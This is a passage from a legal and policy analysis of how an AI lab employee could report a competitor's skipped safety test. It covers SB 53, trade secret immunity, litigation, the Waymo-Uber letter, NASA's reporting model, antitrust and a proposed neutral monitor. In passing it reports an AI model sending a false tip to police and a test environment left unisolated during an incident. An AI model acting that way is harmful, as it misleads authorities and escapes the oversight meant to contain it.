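Lab B would learn the most if the attorney general sued. The attorney general would have to include in the public complaint which promise Lab A broke and for which model, but wouldn't need to reproduce any of Lab A's prompts. A settlement might also require Lab A to run the test and publish a corrected transparency report. When the FTC settles a case, it normally publishes its complaint and the proposed order, then accepts public comments for 30 days. Lab B could use that time to argue that the order was too weak.

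An agency can also publish its conclusion and keep the evidence confidential. If it announced that "Lab A released this model without a test that its framework required," competitors would learn nothing they could use to build their own models, but Lab B would know enough to question Lab A, stop relying on Lab A's model or consider suing over the letter. Lab B would have to trust the agency's judgment, though, because it couldn't check the logs.

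Agencies say very little before they reach that point. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicly accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released a new coding model. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state". A competitor that asked about Lab A could expect a similar answer, and if the office later dropped the case, it might never explain why.

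Other labs learn the least when they see only an anonymized summary. From January 1, 2027, the attorney general must report each year on disclosures by covered employees, and OES must report on critical safety incidents. Both reports combine information from different cases and leave out anything that would compromise a trade secret. The attorney general must also protect the employees' confidentiality.

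That is difficult when the law covers so few companies. Suppose there are five large frontier developers and the report mentions that one skipped a biological-weapons test. Lab B knows it ran its own test, which leaves four labs. If three of those have published detailed results, Lab B can identify Lab A, and Lab A's managers may be able to identify the engineer. The attorney general might therefore write only that some employees had reported failures to follow a framework, which would not help Lab B. The report could also come late. If the office reviews the engineer's disclosure just after finishing one annual report, the next is almost a year away.

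No American law requires officials to warn other labs about what they learn from a report. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, identifies a similar weakness in Europe. OpenAI told EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but EU rules don't require developers to share the lessons routinely with the rest of the industry. GovAI wants governments to make sure that they do, and it wants independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses. These changes would help labs avoid each other's accidents, but Lab B wouldn't necessarily learn who had broken a promise to it.

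### Using a court instead

Lab B can't enforce SB 53 itself, but it may be able to sue Lab A over the letter, for breach of contract or fraud. It should base its complaint on the letter and Lab A's public statements, and use nothing the engineer sent.

If the judge denies Lab A's motion to dismiss the suit, Lab B can demand the logs in discovery. Lab A will then ask the judge for a protective order, which limits who can see documents and what they can do with them. These orders often let a competitor's staff see ordinary confidential documents but reserve the most sensitive material for outside lawyers, approved independent experts and the court.

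Judges may also keep this material from a company's own lawyers. In *Brown Bag Software v. Symantec* (1992), the Ninth Circuit upheld such an order. The in-house lawyer advised his company on contracts, marketing and employment, and the court doubted that he could keep a competitor's secrets out of that advice. Lab B's outside lawyer could still tell its managers that the evidence was strong and that they should reject a low settlement offer, but he couldn't tell them what was in the logs.

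Lab B's managers might learn more as the case went on. In *Kamakana v. Honolulu* (2006), the Ninth Circuit held that a party needs compelling reasons to seal documents that bear on the outcome of a case. Protecting trade secrets can be a compelling reason, but avoiding embarrassment or further lawsuits generally isn't. A judge would therefore probably seal Lab A's prompts and scoring rules but let the public learn that the test never happened. That is better for Lab B than having the information stay in an agency's confidential file, though the case could take years and cost millions of dollars.

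The engineer can give the logs to a judge herself if she sues for retaliation and files them under seal. If Lab A lied about the test to win a federal contract, she may also be able to bring a False Claims Act suit. That suit stays sealed for at least 60 days, and Lab A doesn't receive the complaint until the judge orders it. Lab B isn't a party to either suit, so it would learn only what the judge made public.

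### Richard Jacobs's letter about Uber

In 2017, an insider's allegations reached a competitor through federal officials. Waymo, a self-driving car company that began at Google, had sued Uber that February for misappropriating its trade secrets. Richard Jacobs worked on an Uber team that gathered intelligence about competitors. In April, his manager decided to fire him after hearing that he was sending confidential documents to his personal email, according to a *New York Times* article republished by the NZ Herald. Jacobs resigned by email on April 14 and accused his colleagues of hacking, wiretapping and stealing trade secrets.

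On May 5, Jacobs's lawyer sent a 37-page letter with more detailed accusations to Angela Padilla, one of Uber's in-house lawyers. Jacobs's lawyer also sent a similar letter to the Justice Department, as Fortune (2017) reported from a later hearing. Uber settled with Jacobs and his lawyer for $7.5 million. Uber didn't give the 37-page letter to Waymo, despite months of discovery.

Waymo found out because the judge, William Alsup, had asked federal prosecutors earlier that year to investigate whether anyone had committed a crime. The prosecutors interviewed Jacobs and wrote to Alsup on November 22, a week before the parties were due to choose a jury. According to Axios' *Here's the DOJ's letter that delayed the Waymo-Uber trial* (2017), they told him, among other things, that Jacobs suspected Uber had helped its chief executive communicate secretly with a startup it later bought.

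Alsup passed the information to both sides. He said it would be a "huge injustice" to make Waymo go to trial at once, according to Fortune's *A Federal Judge Scolds Uber in Court* (2017), and moved the trial from December 4 to February 5. On December 15, he released the letter with some passages blacked out. The order from the US District Court (2017) barred Waymo from using those passages outside the lawsuit but didn't restrict anyone who had obtained the letter some other way.

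Judge Alsup learned of the letter 201 days after the lawyer wrote it, and it was partly luck that he learned of it before the trial. He had originally set the trial for October 10 but postponed it because Uber and others had produced many other documents late. Had he kept that date, the letter would have reached him six weeks after the trial began. The prosecutors also had an obvious reason to write to him, since he was already hearing Waymo's lawsuit and had referred the matter to them himself. If Lab B hasn't sued Lab A, a prosecutor who hears from the engineer has no judge to write to and little reason to contact Lab B.

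When lawyers questioned him in court, Jacobs backed away from the claim that he knew Uber had used covert tactics to steal Waymo's trade secrets, according to Axios' *Here's the ex-Uber employee's letter that delayed the Waymo trial* (2017). He said he had little time to review the letter before his lawyer sent it. Padilla testified that Uber had seen the letter as an attempt at extortion.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Omnibus Order* (2018) set out what the jury could hear. In it, Alsup agreed with a court-appointed special master that Uber should have produced the letter. But he excluded the letter as hearsay, unless Uber's arguments made it relevant or Jacobs testified and contradicted it. Waymo could use other evidence on some of the subjects in the letter, including Uber's efforts to learn about Waymo's technology and Uber's use of disappearing messages.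 The companies settled in February 2018, a few days into the trial.

Four of Jacobs's former colleagues sued him for defamation, seeking $10 million, Courthouse News reported. When he settled with them in 2021, he wrote that he had never meant to suggest that they broke the law. His retraction fits his sworn testimony in 2017, though a retraction written for a settlement doesn't prove that the men were innocent. By the time he settled, they had faced years of questions from friends, family and potential employers.

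A competitor may therefore hear an allegation sent through officials before anyone has verified it. The prosecutors told the judge about Jacobs because his claims seemed relevant to the case. An accusation about a missing safety test could do similar damage to the managers it names. But it is easier to check than a claim about a secret spying operation, because an investigator can ask Lab A for the test results.

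### Whether regulators are up to the job

Critics of this route doubt that officials know enough about AI to judge a report. The Institute for Law & AI says that both OES and the attorney general need specialised expertise, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) calls on California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems. The state has started hiring, and one of the paper's writers now works at OES. But another writer has gone to Anthropic and an adviser on the paper has gone to OpenAI, which suggests that governments find it hard to compete for these people.

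Some reports take less expertise to assess than others. A lawyer with no technical training can compare Lab A's framework with its test records and notice that a test is missing, but she would need an expert to decide whether a test Lab A did run was good enough. The attorney general can hire one, or send the report to the federal government and ask NIST's staff for help.

A lack of legal authority is harder to fix. The attorney general's mandate is unclear when a lab hasn't broken the law, and OES has no clear power to make a lab change its behavior. State attorneys general can still ask questions. In August 2026, several of them wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they said OpenAI had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated. A public letter like this puts pressure on a lab and informs its competitors,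 but the lab may not have to comply.

California may soon go further, though its current proposals are not yet law. In November 2026, the state published recommendations for wider incident reporting, independent testing, state baseline safety standards, and authority to order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. If legislators adopted the baseline standards, a lab that skipped a required test would break the law even if it had never promised to run it, and the immunity would cover more reports. Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator have also introduced a bill to tighten oversight and slow down AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

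State officials' political interests make it easier for a lab to claim that an investigation is political. Governor Gavin Newsom's press release announcing the recommendations, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), accused President Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". Bonta is an elected official who would enforce one AI law while campaigning for another. Federal officials have their own conflicts, since the government buys AI from some of the companies it might investigate.

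The engineer can reduce this problem by choosing among several recipients or reporting to more than one. The group that wrote to OpenAI included Brenna Bird, Iowa's Republican attorney general, so officials outside Newsom's party are also interested in the subject. And a politician who wants to fine Lab A under SB 53 has to persuade a judge, who can throw out a weak case.

Labs may also respond to tougher enforcement by writing less down. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report, which explains what failed and what engineers knew, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next accident. GovAI suggests trying safe harbors for labs that report early and honestly. That is reasonable for accidents, but the protection should not cover a lab that claimed to have run a test it had skipped, or one that came forward only after learning that an employee had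 reported it.

Delay is the most serious objection if a dangerous model is already in use, though companies can cause delay as well as officials. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and Hoefer reports that the company didn't detect this until late September or tell the police until early October. An insider who noticed the tip in July could have saved two months by reporting it. But the attorney general would still need time to investigate, and SB 53 provides only for penalties after a violation. To stop Lab A from offering the untested model in the meantime, the office would probably have to ask for an injunction under California's general law against unfair business practices, and a judge might not grant one.

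If the engineer thinks people could be hurt within days, she shouldn't wait for her lawyer to assemble a file. She can call the attorney general's office and say which test is missing and why the danger is urgent, without having to reveal any trade secrets. Her lawyer can send the logs afterward.

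## Neutral intermediaries and advance consent between labs

The attorney general can do little if Lab A skips a test that it promised only in its letter to Lab B, because breaking such a promise usually breaks no law. Even when a lab does break the law, its competitors may never hear about it. A private body that served several labs could investigate broken promises as well as violations of law, and it could tell every lab that relied on a promise whether Lab A had kept it.

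Section 1833(b) doesn't list private bodies as recipients. In *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection*, Menell (2017) designed the immunity around intermediaries that already had duties of secrecy. An engineer who sends test logs to a private body therefore needs a legal basis. She could argue that the person who opened them was an attorney, that they reached an official "indirectly", or that Lab A had agreed to the disclosure beforehand.

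### If the intermediary's staff are attorneys

A nonprofit can receive the logs if the person who opens them is a lawyer and the engineer meets the other conditions of the immunity. But like Lab B's lawyer, this lawyer may have to tell his own client, the nonprofit, what he learns. If labs fund the nonprofit or sit on its board, telling the nonprofit is nearly as bad as telling a competitor. The engineer is better off with a lawyer who takes her on as a client, even for a single consultation.

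The lawyer may then need technical help, because he can see that a file has no entry for the biological-weapons test but may not know whether Lab A ran the same test under another name. If he shows the logs to a biologist, he discloses them to someone who is neither an attorney nor an official.

The lawyer could argue that the biologist is only his assistant. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument when it held that attorney-client privilege could cover what a client told an accountant who was helping the client's lawyer understand the case. But that ruling was about who has to testify, and a judge might not extend it to trade secrets. The lawyer can avoid most of the risk by blacking out the prompts and scores and asking the biologist only about the names and dates of the tests.

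The immunity still requires a suspected violation of law. If the lawyer concludes that Lab A only broke a promise, neither of them has a basis for sending the logs to anyone else.

### Reaching an official "indirectly"

Suppose the engineer gives the logs to a nonprofit that has no lawyers, on the written condition that it deliver them to the California attorney general. The statute covers a disclosure to an official "either directly or indirectly" and doesn't limit who may deliver it. Congress listed attorneys separately, so "indirectly" would add almost nothing if it covered only reports sent through an attorney. Courts try to avoid readings that leave words in a statute without effect.

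Lab A can reasonably answer that the word would still have some effect on a narrower reading. It would cover, for example, a report that the engineer left with an agency's receptionist or uploaded to a hotline that a contractor runs for the agency. Neither the receptionist nor the contractor is an independent organisation that reads the logs and decides what to do with them. If any organisation counted, a leaker could always claim that an official would have heard eventually.

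Courts have given little guidance on indirect disclosure to the government. Michael Pircio's documents reached the SEC indirectly, through his lawyer, but the statute separately covers disclosures to lawyers. The closest analogy is *Tides v. Boeing*, in which two auditors who spoke to a newspaper lost even though the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who "cause information to be provided" to certain recipients. That wording is close to providing information indirectly. An employee who gives the logs to a confidential intermediary that has promised to deliver them has a much better case than one who goes to a newspaper, but a judge may be just as wary of a loose connection to the government.

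The engineer can strengthen her argument by naming the official when she hands over the logs. It also helps if the intermediary promises in writing to keep them confidential and deliver them within days, and does so. Her argument is weaker if the intermediary can hold on to the logs or also plans to tell Lab B, because she then has a purpose beyond reporting a violation of law. If the intermediary reports only to other labs, the word "indirectly" can't help her, because no official receives anything.

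### Consent given beforehand

Disclosing a trade secret is misappropriation only if the owner hasn't consented. Labs could therefore agree by contract to let a monitor, or one another, receive specified information. This would protect the engineer even if nobody had broken a law, and the contract could release her from her NDA. It would also protect Lab B if it received information that Lab A had authorised her to send, because she would breach no duty by sending it and Lab B would not be relying on improper means.

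Companies already make agreements like this. A patent owner that licenses an invention often has the right to send an independent accountant to check the licensee's sales records. The accountant sees everything but tells the patent owner only whether the licensee paid the correct royalties and, if not, how much it owes. An agreement between AI labs could work the same way, with a clause like this:

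> Any current or former worker may tell the monitor, in confidence, whether the company kept a listed safety commitment, and may show the monitor any relevant records. The company consents to these disclosures. It will not sue, retaliate or enforce any confidentiality agreement because of them.

The engineer needs to be able to enforce that clause herself. If it appears only in a contract between labs, Lab A could argue that she isn't a party to it. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let an employee sue under her employer's contract with a payroll company, because helping employees wasn't a motivating purpose of that contract. The labs should state in their contract that protecting workers is one of its purposes, and each lab should copy the clause into its employment agreements.

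The labs should also decide how one of them can withdraw its consent. If Lab A could cancel overnight, it could skip a test and then cancel before anyone reported it. A better rule would require 90 days' notice and preserve consent for reports about anything that happened before the withdrawal took effect.

Even broad consent from a lab has limits. Lab A can't authorise anyone to reveal a supplier's secrets, and it can't waive its users' privacy rights or the government's rules on classified information. It also needs to keep its own information secret to preserve its trade secret rights. It should keep those rights if it shows the information to a monitor under a strict duty of confidence, but it might lose them if it shows the information to several competitors without that duty.

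The main difficulty is getting labs to sign. Each lab would give up some control over its staff and records, and in exchange it would get the same assurance about its competitors that they get about it. That is a good trade for a lab that intends to keep its promises and worries that others won't. A lab that expects to break its promises won't sign unless customers, insurers or governments insist, though its refusal would at least be public.

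### The bodies that already exist

The engineer can already get help from several legal support groups. Psst, a nonprofit for technology workers, runs an encrypted "digital safe" where workers can leave information, and its lawyers can look for others with the same concern. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The engineer could ask, for example, whether a lab could responsibly release a model as capable as hers without testing it for biological-weapons risk. But Lab A has no duty to show these groups its records.

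The nearest thing to advance consent is an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. So competing labs can be persuaded to exchange sensitive safety information, but each company decides what to share and who shares it. An employee can't use the agreement to report her own employer, and it doesn't cover broken promises. The Forum also answers to its members, so it would be a poor judge of a complaint against one of them.

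The White House Accord will soon bring outside auditors into Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves".

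The Accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the White House published in December. Each company must form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

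None of these dated commitments requires an auditor to accept reports from employees or to tell the other signatories what it finds. A lab could add both duties to the contract with its auditor. This month is a good time to ask for this, because the labs have to sign those contracts by the end of the year.

Auditors' staff may need protection too. Gitau and colleagues point out that outside researchers often test a lab's models under an unpaid partnership. These researchers could discover that the lab had reported its test results selectively, but even the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act wouldn't treat them as the lab's workers.

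The signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines. Six countries and ten companies signed it in November 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are among them, but Google and Meta are not. Lab A could probably sign the Call and skip the biological-weapons test without having to alert anyone, because a missing test isn't an incident until something goes wrong.

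### Licensed verifiers in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, want the government to license private organisations to check AI labs. In June 2026 they released a long draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In July they introduced a shorter bill drawn from it, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

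The July bill would make large developers hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed their published safety frameworks. Developers couldn't make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The very largest developers would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safety measures were good enough. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, this group would include companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development, measured over 36 months.

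A developer would have to give a verifier unredacted records and access to its staff, with only narrow confidentiality rules to protect trade secrets. If it refused, it would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to a Commerce Department official and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have seven more to judge the response. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy and justify its redactions. Officials could ask for a review of any redactions that seemed too broad. Lab B could then learn about a serious failure without seeing Lab A's prompts.

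The bill does much less for an insider who wants to start an investigation. If a verifier interviewed the engineer, she could answer its questions, because Lab A would have to provide access to its staff. Her position would be weaker if she wrote to the verifier unprompted. The June draft doesn't list verifiers among the recipients of protected reports, and the summary of the July bill doesn't describe a whistleblower section.

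She could argue that by giving the logs to the verifier, she disclosed them "indirectly" to an official. This argument would be stronger here than for an ordinary nonprofit, because a verifier must report to an official and give the government its supporting materials on request. But Lab A could reply that no official asked for her logs. Congress could settle this by adding licensed verifiers to the recipients in section 1833(b).

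The bill also wouldn't help much with a promise that appears only in a private letter, because the yearly audit compares a lab's conduct with its published framework. The bill could displace parts of SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. The engineer could still claim the immunity if she suspected a violation of the new federal rules, but it is unclear whether SB 53's protection from retaliation would survive.

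The bill has made little progress. The House referred it to two committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A month later, one of its sponsors was still pushing for a committee vote and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

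CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed the bill. But DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours of its release. Democrats take control of the House in January, so the sponsors may have to change the bill before they try again.

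### How pilots report to NASA

Aviation has had a neutral intermediary for fifty years. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

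The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 it handed the job to NASA, which had technical expertise and no power to punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports.

A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA a form with their name and phone number on a detachable strip. Analysts read the report and can call the reporter with questions. They then remove the identifying details and return the strip, stamped with the date. NASA keeps no record of who wrote the report, and the reporter has proof of sending it. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or others who can fix it. NASA also adds the anonymous version to a public database.

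The FAA also can't use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it will usually waive the penalty as long as the violation was inadvertent, the person reported it within ten days, and the FAA has found no other violation by that person in the past five years.

AI labs could copy several parts of this system. The engineer should get a dated receipt, which would help her show when and why she disclosed the logs. The analysts should be able to question her before they remove her name. The people who receive reports should not also impose penalties.

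But NASA's system mostly collects reports of honest mistakes, and Lab A may have skipped its test on purpose. Anonymity is also much easier to preserve among hundreds of thousands of pilots than among a few labs. And if an alert left out Lab A's name, Lab B wouldn't know to stop trusting Lab A.

NASA's analysts work for a federal program. If Congress gave a similar job to a federal agency with no power to punish labs, trade secret law would let the engineer give its officials the logs directly, so she wouldn't need the "indirectly" argument. She would still need to suspect a violation of law, unless Congress changed that condition too.

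### What the 2015 cybersecurity law lets companies share

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets competitors exchange defensive measures and technical details of cyber threats, such as a software vulnerability or a hacker's methods. Companies can share this information with one another or with the government even if other laws might forbid it. They must first remove any personal information they know isn't directly related to the threat. A company that follows the rules is protected from lawsuits over the sharing.

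The act exempts exchanges from antitrust law when they serve a cybersecurity purpose, but it doesn't allow competitors to fix prices, organise boycotts or exchange customer lists and future business plans. It also provides that a company doesn't lose trade secret protection by giving information to the government, and it exempts that information from public-records law.

The act would cover some AI safety incidents. For example, if Lab A's model broke into Lab B's servers, Lab B could warn other labs about the technique. The act wouldn't cover the missing biological-weapons test, which isn't a cyber threat. It also authorises sharing by companies, so it wouldn't help an employee who acted against her company's wishes.

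The act may have expired. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it that November. In June 2026, DLA Piper warned that the protections would expire again on September 30 unless Congress acted. It is unclear whether Congress did so in time, so a lab should confirm that the act is in force before relying on it. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have extended the act to 2035, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, but the July bill dropped the extension.

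One clause of the act preserves its protections for information that companies shared before the act expired. An agreement between AI labs should do the same, because nobody will send a monitor sensitive records if the protection could disappear afterward.

### Antitrust limits on what labs can tell each other

Lab A can waive its own trade secret claims, but it can't waive antitrust law, which protects customers and the public. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Companies and people harmed by such an agreement can recover three times their losses.

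Exchanging information with a competitor isn't automatically illegal. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court said that even an exchange of price data can sometimes make a market more competitive. Courts consider how concentrated the industry is and what kind of information the companies share. Old, general or public information is safer than current details about a particular company.

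Using an intermediary doesn't by itself remove the antitrust risk. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), an appeals court allowed a lawsuit to proceed against oil companies that had exchanged salary data with a consultant's help. A few companies lead AI development, so a judge would look closely at any exchange between them. It would be fairly safe to tell Lab B that Lab A skipped a listed test in March, but much riskier to say when Lab A plans to release its next model or how much computing power it has reserved.

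The signatories could also face an antitrust case if they responded to a finding by agreeing to stop doing business with Lab A. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), clothing makers had agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs, and had set up private tribunals to judge violations. The Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal even if the copying was wrongful. Lab B can decide by itself to stop using Lab A's model, but it shouldn't coordinate that decision with other labs.

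A good safety reason may not rescue an agreement that reduces competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. The Court has been more tolerant of private safety standards, which can help buyers compare products. But in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) it recognised that competitors can abuse these standards, and said fair procedures are needed to prevent this. An agreement to run and report on certain tests is therefore easier to defend than an agreement to delay new models.

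Before they start, the labs could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. In 2000, the department gave a favourable answer to an electric power research group whose members wanted to exchange cybersecurity information. A letter wouldn't stop private lawsuits, but it would reveal the worst problems early.

### A workable channel

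Suppose that Lab A, Lab B and several other labs sign an agreement that lists their safety commitments, including the biological-weapons test. They adopt the consent clause and appoint a monitor with access to their records. They also pay into a fund for independent lawyers, whom they can't instruct or dismiss. A report would then go through these steps:

1. The engineer contacts one of the lawyers, who takes her on as a client. She gives the lawyer the logs and a short account of what happened, and leaves out the training method.
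2. The lawyer writes a summary that names the commitment, the model and the approximate date. She removes the engineer's name, the prompts and the scores, and keeps the logs in a sealed file.
3. The monitor asks Lab A for its own records of the test. It asks about the other listed tests at the same time, so that the question doesn't point to one employee. Its experts read the records at Lab A's offices and don't take copies.
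4. The monitor sends Lab A a draft finding. Lab A has 14 days to correct mistakes, explain itself and identify any trade secrets in the draft. It can ask for different wording but can't veto the finding.
5. The monitor sends the same finding to every signatory on the same day. It states whether Lab A kept the commitment, broke it or didn't provide enough evidence, and whether Lab A has since fixed the problem.

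If the lawyer suspects a violation of law, she can send the logs to the attorney general under the federal immunity at any stage, whatever the monitor decides. The monitor should also have a duty to warn the government of imminent danger. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers 72 hours to do this, which is a sensible limit here too.

### The Lab A report in this channel

The engineer calls the lawyer on a Monday. The lawyer needs five days to prepare the summary, and Lab A has ten days to open its records. The monitor's experts take a week to compare the records with the commitment, which brings them to day 22. Lab A uses its full 14 days to reply, and the monitor takes another seven to consider the reply. On day 43, Lab B and the other signatories receive this message:

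> Lab A released its current model without the biological-weapons test listed in the agreement. It has now scheduled the test.

Lab B has learned in about six weeks that it can't rely on the promise. It hasn't seen any prompts, scores or training details, so Lab A would have little basis for a trade secret claim against it. The engineer has acted with Lab A's consent throughout, and she is protected even though Lab A may have broken no law.

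Lab A might instead reply that it ran a different test that was just as good. The monitor would then have to judge a scientific dispute, and its finding should state that Lab A broke the commitment but offered a substitute. If Lab A refuses to open its records, the monitor can report the refusal. The other labs will then know that Lab A broke the agreement, even though they won't know what happened.

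Lab A might also give the monitor false records. The lawyer could disprove them with the engineer's copy, but that would reveal that someone had made a copy, which might identify the engineer. The lawyer should ask her before using it, and should consider whether the false records are evidence of fraud that should go to the attorney general.

The channel doesn't work if Lab A never signs. The engineer could still use the lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but she would have no consent to rely on if Lab A had broken only a private promise.

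Six weeks is also too long in an emergency, when the lawyer should call the authorities first and leave the monitor's investigation for later.

### If the monitor is captured or leaks

A monitor that depends on labs for its income may become reluctant to upset them. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the campaign group Transparency Coalition, compares AI auditors to financial accounting firms, which can be too close to their clients. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Enron collapsed the following year after years of misleading accounts.

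The labs can reduce this risk by paying fixed fees into a common fund and appointing the monitor for one long term. They should also forbid the monitor to sell them other services. The June draft would go further by letting the government revoke a verifier's licence if it lost its independence from the AI industry. No regulator would have that power over a monitor appointed by private agreement unless the labs chose a licensed verifier.

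Menell listed an untrustworthy intermediary among the limits of his proposal. The separate lawyer helps if Lab A may have broken the law, because a captured monitor can't stop her from going to the attorney general. But if Lab A has broken only a private promise, the monitor could suppress the report. The agreement should therefore let the lawyer tell every signatory's outside counsel which commitment the report concerns if the monitor hasn't issued a finding within 60 days. Lab A would have to consent to this beforehand, and a lab that trusted the monitor would have little reason to object.

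Suppose one of the monitor's experts leaks Lab A's scoring method to a friend at Lab B. Lab A could sue the expert and probably the monitor, and Lab B could be liable if it used the method. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't protect a licensed verifier from such a suit, because the verifier's immunity covers losses from a catastrophe, not leaked secrets. If the engineer followed the agreement, she shouldn't be liable for the expert's conduct, but Lab A might still suspect her and sue.

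The monitor can limit the damage from a leak by keeping as little information as possible. Experts who read records at Lab A's offices and take no copies have less to leak, though they can still remember what they read. California courts would rarely enforce a ban on joining a competitor, so the monitor may do better to hire academics and retired engineers who have no plans to join a lab.

A court could also order the monitor to hand over its files, for instance if Lab B sued Lab A over the broken promise and demanded the monitor's notes. Attorney-client privilege should protect what the engineer told her lawyer, but it probably wouldn't cover the monitor's records. The agreement should require the monitor to warn Lab A and the engineer's lawyer before handing anything over, so that they can ask the judge to seal the trade secrets and anything that could identify the engineer.
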